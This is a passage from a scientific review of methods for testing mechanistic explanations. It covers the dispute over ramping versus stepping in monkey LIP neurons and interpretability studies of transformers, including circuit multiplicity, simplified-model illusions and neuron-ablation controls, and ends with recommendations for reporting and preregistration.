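The result can depend heavily on such assumptions, as a dispute about how neurons behave during decisions shows. In a standard experiment, a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving and reports its choice by looking at one of two targets. Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region involved in planning eye movements, gradually raise or lower their average firing rate as the monkey decides. Researchers commonly took these ramps to mean that the neurons add up evidence until it reaches a threshold.

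Abrupt steps can produce the same average. Suppose a neuron jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second once per trial, at a random time between 200 and 700 milliseconds. At 450 milliseconds, it will have jumped in half of the trials, so the average is 30. The average rises in a straight line even though no single trial contains a ramp.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, compared the two possibilities on single trials from 40 neurons whose average firing rates ramped. In their ramping model, the rate drifts up or down with random noise and stops if it reaches an upper limit. In their stepping model, the rate jumps once, at a random time, to a high or low level. They compared the models using a score that, like the Akaike criterion, penalizes complexity. The stepping model scored better for 31 neurons,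 and the evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in six. Stepping also reproduced the variance of the responses better, with an R² of 0.40 against −0.49 for ramping, a worse fit than a flat line.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, objected that the steps could occur at any time, while the ramps had to start at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey used only about 70–310 milliseconds of evidence in trials that showed 500–1,000 milliseconds of motion, so it could have started using the evidence at different times in different trials. They also pointed to experiments that presented the evidence as a sequence of shapes. If each neuron steps only once, later shapes should change the average rate less, because more neurons will already have stepped, but the later shapes did not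 have a smaller effect. This result is better evidence than another comparison of scores, because the two accounts predict different results.

In *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) maintained that they had claimed only a better statistical description of most of the neurons. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it is based on comparing only one set of stepping equations with one set of ramping equations.

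Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found a problem with those ramping equations. When the evidence pointed away from a neuron's preferred target, the modelled rate could fall to almost zero, but real neurons levelled off at about 10 spikes per second. Every late spike therefore counted heavily against ramping. Zylberberg and Shadlen simulated ramping neurons and analysed them with the original code, which classified all but one of the simulated datasets correctly. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same rates, the analysis strongly favoured stepping, even though the simulated neurons still ramped.

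If this explanation is right, the bias should be weaker in real neurons that almost stop firing. The ramping model scored better for five of the nine neurons whose low rate was under 2 spikes per second, but for only four of the other 31. This fits the explanation, although Zylberberg and Shadlen did not build and test a corrected ramping model.

*Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski et al., 2019) extended the ramping model with a baseline above zero and a curve that compresses its output. The extended model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model did. For many neurons, though, the fitted ramps contained so much random movement that they were less distinct from steps.

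Recording many neurons at once gives a clearer view of a single decision. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at a time and combined their activity into one weighted sum. On single trials, the sum wandered as it rose or fell, and its growing variance and correlations over time roughly matched those of a noisy accumulation of evidence. One set of weights came from fitting ramps, which could have favoured this result, but a simple average of the neurons that responded to one target gave very similar traces.

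These recordings are good evidence that the LIP population accumulates evidence, but weaker evidence that each neuron does. Latimer and colleagues noted in 2015 that a population's activity can ramp if its neurons step at different times.

### A third possibility

Unlike a comparison of the ramping and stepping models, the landscape method can show that both are wrong, because it isn't limited to their two shapes. A straight slope produces ramping. A barrier on each side of the starting point produces stepping, because the state stays near that point until a random push carries it over one of them. In the 2021 simulations, Genkin and colleagues recovered both shapes from 200 trials each.

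In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues used a later version on monkeys that judged whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares. The landscape they found sloped down towards the correct choice and had a single barrier on the way to the wrong one, so it fit neither shape. Easier checkerboards gave a steeper slope and a higher barrier. A correct decision therefore resembles a ramp, while an error needs enough noise to push the state over the barrier.

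Each neuron also had its own tuning curve for x. These curves explained why neurons with very different average responses could follow the same landscape. Replacing the landscape, the tuning curves or both with straight lines made the fit significantly worse.

In the two monkeys, the model explained a median of only 28% and 20% of the variation in a neuron's spike times, but no model of firing rates can predict the random timing of individual spikes. Genkin and colleagues estimated this randomness separately and found that it correlated at 0.80 and 0.73 with the variation that their model left unexplained. They conclude that the model accounts for nearly all the variation that any model of rates could explain. The correlation alone doesn't show that the two amounts are equal, but it makes it much less likely that the low scores reflect a serious error.

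A harder test was to predict each neuron's activity from the other neurons recorded at the same time. In one monkey, this worked better than using the neuron's own average response, but in the other the advantage was not significant. The fits also failed to converge for 32 of 216 neurons. The results come from premotor cortex, so they don't establish what happens in LIP. The method also makes assumptions, including that there is a single hidden variable, so it could give a misleading landscape for a system that needs two.

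More flexible methods can also miss the right mechanism. Steinemann and colleagues found that some LIP neurons seem to represent the evidence at each moment while others represent the running total. They argue that, without a clear hypothesis, a general search for patterns in the population would miss this arrangement.

### Models of visual cortex with different insides

Most networks that predict neurons well are much harder to interpret than a landscape. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether such networks have similar internal activity. They trained eight network designs to predict V1 activity in three freely moving mice from video of what the mice saw. All eight had the same data and training goal and differed only in the part that processes each video frame. The researchers then froze the networks, showed them artificial images, and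 trained linear readouts to identify properties of those images from the networks' internal activity.

Two networks with almost the same held-out score gave these results:

| Test | Network from earlier work | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with V1 responses | 0.527 | 0.533 |
| Score for detecting a target at different contrasts | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Accuracy at identifying one of eight orientations | 77.6% | 61.4% |

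The designs also differed in their distributions of tuning, including how selective units were for orientation. An analyst who treated the units as a guide to V1 could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which network they chose, and the prediction scores would give little reason to prefer one network over another.

Across the eight designs, held-out scores still correlated at 0.79 with accuracy on orientation and at 0.88 with the contrast score. But eight designs is a small sample, and a readout shows only what information is available inside a network, not whether the network uses it to predict V1.

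### Stand-ins that fail on new inputs

Interpretability researchers often simplify a network's activity before they explain it, for instance by keeping only its few strongest directions, so in effect they explain a simplified version of the network. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) checked whether such versions still match the original on unfamiliar inputs in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

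They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. After "([]{", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}". The depth of a position is the number of brackets still open there. The training strings had 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The transformers seemed to compute the depth in the first layer and use it in the second to find the matching bracket.

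An attention head compares lists of numbers, called queries and keys, to determine which earlier positions it reads from. Friedman and colleagues reduced these lists in the second layer to their strongest directions and ran the network with the reduced lists. With four directions, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100% of new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, so it would have passed a normal held-out test. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. A version with eight directions did badly on some strings of depth 11 and 12 that the original could handle.

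The strongest directions seemed to capture coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but miss finer ones. Suppose the difference between odd and even depths accounts for a variance of 9, and the finer differences in depth account for 0.5. Dropping the finer differences removes only about 5% of the variance, but the network can then no longer distinguish depth 3 from depth 5. This may not matter in simple strings, where few brackets could be the match.

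Another simplification had the opposite effect. A head normally spreads its attention over several positions, but Friedman and colleagues made it read only the highest-scoring one. The simplified version matched the original on every test except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. An analyst who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deeper strings. The two simplifications failed in different ways, so a simplification that matches the original on one kind of new input may not match it on another.

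Friedman and colleagues also found this problem in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time. When they kept 16 of the 64 directions in one head, the network matched the original's predictions on 75% of characters in repeated names in Java, but on as few as 61% in other programming languages. There was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java. These models are small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might do more damage than simplifying one head.

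### Trying the method on a known mechanism

Ding and colleagues checked their method with a model recovery test on simulated visual cells whose mechanism they knew. In the simulations of ramping neurons, the original code recovered ramping from neurons that could fall silent, but not from neurons with a more realistic low firing rate. A recovery test is therefore informative only if the known system shares the features of real data that could make the method identify the wrong mechanism.

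It also helps if the known system doesn't come from the method's own equations. For the checkerboard study, Genkin and colleagues simulated a network in which two groups of excitatory neurons compete through a group of inhibitory ones. The theory of this network implies a slope towards the correct choice and a barrier before the wrong one. The landscape method recovered both from the simulated spikes.

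Researchers can plant a mechanism in an artificial network by setting the weights or activations themselves. When Korznikov and colleagues did this to test sparse autoencoders, the reconstruction score did not show which type of autoencoder had recovered the most planted directions.

The bracket task would also suit such a test. Researchers have already written out an algorithm a transformer can use to solve it, so someone could build that transformer and see whether keeping its strongest directions reveals the algorithm. Failure would be more informative than success, because a mechanism designed by a person is probably tidier than one a network learns.

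### A testing procedure

The cell from the background section, which a cosine and a straight-sided curve fitted equally well, can serve as an example.

1. **Name the rival forms.** List at least two, and state their secondary assumptions, such as when a ramp may start. Give each rival its most plausible version.
2. **Find inputs where they disagree.** For this cell, the two curves differ by 1.7 spikes per second at 45°. If responses vary between repeats with a standard deviation of 5, about 78 repeats will put the two predictions three standard errors apart.
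3. **Fix the predictions.** Before collecting the new data, write down what each form predicts and which results would count against it.
4. **Test on shifted inputs and interventions.** For a cell in motor cortex, this could mean changing the arm's posture. For a network, it could mean using longer or deeper inputs, or replacing part of its internal activity.
5. **Compare the winner with a flexible benchmark and a noise ceiling.** The best of the named forms may still be a poor one.
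6. **Run model recovery.** Simulate realistic data from each rival in turn and count how often the analysis identifies the right one. Researchers can do this before the experiment, which also shows how much data they will need.

Each step catches some errors and misses others:

| Step | Error it catches | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Name rivals | Accepting a form because it fits, when another fits equally well | The true mechanism is not on the list |
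| Find disagreements | Collecting more data that can't separate the rivals | The rivals differ only on inputs that nobody can test |
| Fix predictions | Adjusting a form after seeing the result | A wrong form predicts correctly for another reason |
| Shift inputs and intervene | A stand-in works only on familiar inputs | Different mechanisms respond to the change in the same way |
| Use a benchmark and ceiling | The winner is only the least bad form | Every model lacks an important input |
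| Run model recovery | The method favours one answer whatever the truth | Real data mislead the method in a way that the simulation leaves out |

Researchers should interpret a failed prediction as carefully as a successful one. In the first comparison of ramps and steps, the ramping model may have done worse partly because it had a fixed starting time and no lower limit, neither of which is essential to the idea that neurons accumulate evidence. Before rejecting a mechanism, researchers should vary such details and see whether the prediction still fails.

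## How far conclusions depend on the analyst's choices, and what to report

The fixed starting time of the ramps was one of many choices that an analyst could have made differently. Analysts usually publish the result of only one combination of choices. Researchers have begun to measure how much conclusions about artificial networks depend on these choices. Some repeat an analysis with thousands of different settings, and others study networks small enough for them to list every explanation that meets the usual standards.

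### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) made such a list for networks that compute simple logical functions. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either condition holds. To explain the network, an analyst has to work out which steps it takes and which units carry them out.

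Many analysts first look for a circuit that produces the same outputs as the whole network, then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues tested the possible circuits one by one and found 85 whose outputs were always correct. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and accepted an interpretation if the gate's output always matched the unit's activity. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

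Other analysts start with an algorithm and look for units that carry out its steps. They test a match by giving those units the activity they would have on a different input and checking whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two XOR algorithms. Both passed this test perfectly, and between them they matched the network in 159 different ways.

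These totals overstate how many different algorithms fit, because they count the same algorithm again when it appears in different units. But two different algorithms passed a demanding intervention test in the same network, so passing that test does not show which algorithm a network uses. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual criteria lack *identifiability*, meaning that they do not single out one explanation.

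The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because it left fewer units spare. Language models have far more units than these networks but also compute far more functions, so it is hard to predict which effect would dominate.

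Having several working explanations of a network matters much more to someone who wants to change the network than to someone who only wants to predict its answers. Explanations that place a step in different units lead to different choices about which unit to alter. For prediction, there is a good argument that the number of explanations doesn't matter as long as they work. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

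### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Social scientists use *multiverse analysis* to measure how much a result depends on the analyst. They repeat a study's analysis with every reasonable combination of choices, such as which data to exclude and which variables to adjust for. *IPMAN* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes a related method, the specification curve, which arranges the results in order and shows the choices behind each.

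In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied this approach to circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model's task was to complete sentences like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a key to", where the right answer is "Anna", the indirect object. Mahale was interested in the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document how high-risk systems reach decisions. If a company documents its system with a circuit, a second analyst using the same tools should reach a compatible conclusion.

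Mahale varied seven choices: the method for finding important connections, what replaces the activity outside the circuit, the corrupted prompts, the measure of success, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects them. Every option came from published work. There were 18,480 planned combinations, but one of the seven methods for finding connections crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short claim about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and on few or many components.

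The main result is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs of settings that lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of settings, and n_c is the number that lead to claim c. If six of ten settings lead to "early layers" and four to "late layers", 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, so F is 53%. In Mahale's study, F was 73.2%, and the highest possible value with nine claims is about 89%. The most common claim, from 41.1% of the settings, was that the behaviour involves many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it involves a few components, mainly in late layers.

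Making analysts agree on one choice would not solve the problem:

| What Mahale held constant | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| What replaces activity outside the circuit | 70.1% |
| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Size of the circuit, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

The last row shows that much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which is a result of the analysis and not a choice the analyst makes. But more than a quarter of the pairs of analyses that produced circuits of the same size also disagreed about the layers.

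The 73.2% is not the chance that two real analysts would disagree, because it counts every surviving combination equally, and over half of the survivors used the same measure of success, out of four. About a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits gave the right name only about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names. A careful analyst would probably reject many of these circuits. But even among circuits with 2,000 connections, 57% of pairs led to different claims.

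The claims are also crude, so a behaviour that depends on both early and late layers could lead to either of the two most common ones, depending on which part the circuit included. Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can share a core that produces most of their effect. Mahale therefore checked whether the circuits succeeded on the same prompts. At every size, they agreed barely more often than expected from their accuracy alone, so they do not seem to be interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

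The circuits still contain information about the model. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of the discovered pairs disagreed, compared with 42% of the random pairs. Across all sizes, the discovered circuits' claims were slightly less consistent than those from random circuits of matching sizes, which had a flip rate of 67.7%. This overall comparison is misleading because a large random circuit includes some connections of every component and so always leads to the same claim.

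The study covers one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160m, which has a different design, had not yet been run when Mahale published the results in August 2026.

A circuit can also change when the analyst uses the same method on a new sample of the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, made 100 datasets by sampling at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and looked for a circuit using each one. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.56, close to the 0.54 that two circuits of ten connections would score if they shared seven.

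Some of these circuits matched the model poorly. On the indirect-object task, the circuits found in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Low overlap between such circuits is not surprising, and it does not show that good circuits are equally unstable.

### Neurons that pass the usual controls

Researchers often show that a group of units matters by removing it and comparing the effect with that of removing random units. For example, when the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how much researchers can conclude from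 such a result. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, which is few enough to test them all.

In one experiment, the model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded questions and for ten new ones. Zeroing any subset of the 12 had almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects, so the group looked simple as well as important.

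Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on questions about other capitals, and the answers hardly changed. Their activity had been almost the same for every question. The model depended on this activity, but Yavuz found no sign that it carried information about any particular country.

A second experiment used two-step questions and three other models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. For example, a model asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz recorded 12 neurons while a model answered the first step alone, then copied their activity into the model as it processed the full question. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, compared with none when the copied neurons were chosen at random.

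Changing the answer rarely required the whole group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, eight or seven neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Claiming that the change required a particular set of neurons would therefore be wrong, even though the experiment that suggested this was sound.

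These subsets all come from 12 neurons that Yavuz chose mainly for their individual effects, and other groups might behave differently. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets from the scores for the first word of each answer, without checking the text the model would then produce. Copying activity from an unrelated two-step question also greatly reduced the right answer's lead, so some of the effect is general disruption. Still, the two experiments show that random neurons are too weak a control. Activity from other questions is a better control because it keeps what the questions share and changes only what is specific to each.

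### What to report

Readers can't judge how much a result depends on the analyst unless researchers describe the choices they made and the alternatives they tried. Researchers should start by reporting every form they fitted, including the ones that failed. In the monkey study that opened this reference, the Gaussian's good fit meant little because seven other families of curve fitted too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers may restrict themselves to a short list of possible explanations, but that readers should then treat the restriction as an assumption, not a finding.

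They should also describe the inputs, the rule for keeping units or results, and the share that the rule excluded. One overall figure for that share may not be enough. Mahale's threshold discarded 52% of the settings overall, but 0.3% for one measure of success and 78% for another. Without that breakdown, a reader could not tell that the surviving results mostly reflected a single measure.

Researchers should report a score alongside a flexible benchmark and, for brain recordings, a noise ceiling. They should also score an explanation of a model's behaviour separately on the inputs the model gets right and those it gets wrong. If a model is right 99% of the time, an explanation that always predicts the right answer will match it on 99% of inputs without explaining any of its mistakes.

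Researchers should report the result of a null test. *The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software showed apparent responses in parts of its brain because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. For a neural network, a null test with random weights or shuffled labels can take little compute. The probability that a result would by chance be stronger than those from all 20 randomised versions is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Yavuz's capital-city experiment shows that researchers should also explain what their null test leaves unchanged.

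Predictions are most useful if researchers *preregister* them, which means putting the predictions and the planned analysis on record before seeing the data. Mahale did this and drafted two abstracts to be ready to publish either outcome. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, lists every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, so readers can learn much more than they would from a list of successes. The researchers had also named seven results that would count against their ideas, and two of them occurred.

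Preregistering a prediction is of little use if the prediction could not have failed. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set pass marks for four tests before analysing a small transformer. But McCann acknowledges that three of the tests were bound to succeed on that network, because the explanation was built from its weights. The fourth test failed, with an error 1.74 times the limit. Researchers should therefore say which results would have counted against their explanation.

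Existing proposals have similar requirements. *Evaluating Explanations* makes testable predictions part of the definition of a valid mechanistic explanation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models, requires evaluators to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and gives full credit only if they also state whether they preregistered that interpretation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further and calls prediction the strongest form of evaluation. In its example, two explanations of how a translation model handles gender are equally reproducible and differ only in their predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

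Researchers should also report how the conclusion varies across reasonable settings, and which choices change it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the circuits found from resampled data have an average overlap of at least 0.8. Mahale instead suggests requiring the most common claim to account for a fixed share of the settings, which would be 80% under the most lenient version. No claim in Mahale's study met that threshold. The simplest claim, which had only two possible values, reached 73%.

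An analyst could easily satisfy either rule by trying only settings that agree, so Mahale requires analysts to cite a source for every option, which would make it easier to notice if they left out a well-established one. Even when the settings agree, they could all share a mistake, just as autoencoders with different seeds could.

Finally, a report should state what remains unexplained and the assumptions behind any causal claim. For activation patching, these assumptions include that the circuit contains every pathway that matters and that patching does not activate a normally idle pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found no section on such assumptions in any of the ten interpretability papers they examined. They also found none in a further 30 papers, but the coders read only those papers' abstracts and basic details, so this is weak evidence about the main texts.

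### One published claim in this format

Wang and colleagues published a hand-built circuit for the indirect-object task that is now a standard test case. The circuit includes *Name Mover* heads, which raise the scores of names that appeared earlier in the sentence, and *S-Inhibition* heads, which help the Name Movers avoid the repeated name. In short, they claim that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads explain how the model chooses the right name.

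Later studies make it possible to fill in most of a fuller report. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the hand-built circuit and several automated ones on whether they reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its right answers. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested whether the effect of a Name Mover head depends on what an S-Inhibition head is doing. Together, they give the following:

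| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forms tried | The hand-built circuit and three automated ones, with about 260, 402 and 6,498 connections. With average activity in place of everything outside the circuit, each matches at least 97% of the model's right answers. |
| Inputs and selection | Sentences from 15 templates, each with the names in two orders. The two names are the only possible answers. The circuit leaves out 118 heads (82%). |
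| Score | 0.956, where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The largest automated circuit scores 0.987. |
| Null test | To be added: the scores of random groups of 26 heads from the same layers. |
| Preregistered prediction | A Name Mover's effect stays almost the same when an S-Inhibition head changes. Met in all 8 sentence templates, on 24 new prompts. |
| Spread across settings | 0.956 if average activity replaces the other heads, 0.906 if learned constants do, and 0.644 if activity from sentences with three different names does. |
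| Unexplained | The circuit reproduces only 15% of the model's wrong answers when average activity replaces the other heads. |

The claim would then read, "On these sentences, 26 heads are nearly enough to produce GPT-2 small's right answers when the other heads are set to their average activity, but they do not explain most of its mistakes." This is narrower than the original, but readers can see what supports it and where it might fail. They can also see from the empty entry for the null test that someone could still run that experiment.

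The score of 0.956 barely reflects the circuit's failure to reproduce the model's mistakes, because those mistakes are so rare. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test sets, the model got only 225 of 26,000 sentences wrong. A circuit could miss every one of those errors and lose less than one percentage point of overall agreement. Yet the errors are at least partly systematic. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 selected combinations of a head and a position in the sentence, the circuit reproduced 75% of the errors on held-out sentences, up from 14%. Agreement on the right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

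A high score can mislead. In the same study, one automated circuit scored 1.49, meaning its output favored the right name much more strongly than the model's does. An analyst looking for the highest score would choose this circuit. But a circuit meant to explain the model should score close to 1, and 0.956 is closer than 1.49.

The prediction covers only one connection in the circuit. In the original experiment, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by a median of 2.6% of its typical size. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory, because they have not settled how it compares with control heads. Under Lin and Liu's rewritten version of the claim, Wang and colleagues would also have to test whether patching activates idle pathways.

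### Cost and exploration

All this takes time. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers generally recommend it. Testing many settings often takes less computation than expected. Mahale obtained 15,840 analyses from 1,320 runs of circuit discovery by scoring each run with four measures at three thresholds. But testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Yavuz's 12 neurons have 4,096 subsets, and Goodfire's 18 have 262,144. With a large model, researchers will have to sample the combinations or vary only the choices most likely to matter.

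A more serious objection is that fixed standards could discourage exploration when researchers don't yet know which methods work. Some of the best findings came from looking at data without a clear prediction. For example, Stander and colleagues noticed the coset pattern in a plot that a strict plan to test matrix multiplication might not have included.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared guidelines, partly because of the dispute about permutation networks. To address the worry about creativity, it proposes that the guidelines set only minimum requirements and remain open to revision. It also warns that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. McCann's tests show that this danger is real, since a reader who saw only "three of four passed" would be badly misled.

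Labelling individual claims is probably better than exempting whole studies. Researchers can call a claim *exploratory* if it came from looking at the data, and *confirmatory* if they fixed the prediction before testing it on new data. Yavuz, for example, found that separate subsets were more likely to change an answer when the model was less confident, but labelled this exploratory because the cutoff between high and low confidence came from the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that preregistration allows exploration and shows readers how much searching produced a result. *The Dead Salmons* also does not apply its requirements to work meant to generate hypotheses.

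Exploratory reports would still need some of the items above. Listing the forms tried and the units excluded takes little effort, and other researchers need that information to design a good confirmatory test. A null test on a promising pattern can also keep researchers from spending months on an artefact.

The label "confirmatory" is reliable only if the researcher is honest, and cheating is unusually easy with artificial networks. Neuroscientists usually have to experiment on animals to learn how an experiment will turn out, but an interpretability researcher can often run one in an afternoon, see that it works, and only then register the prediction. A public timestamp would not reveal that the experiment came first. A confirmatory result is therefore more convincing when someone else chooses the test inputs or trains a new network for the test.
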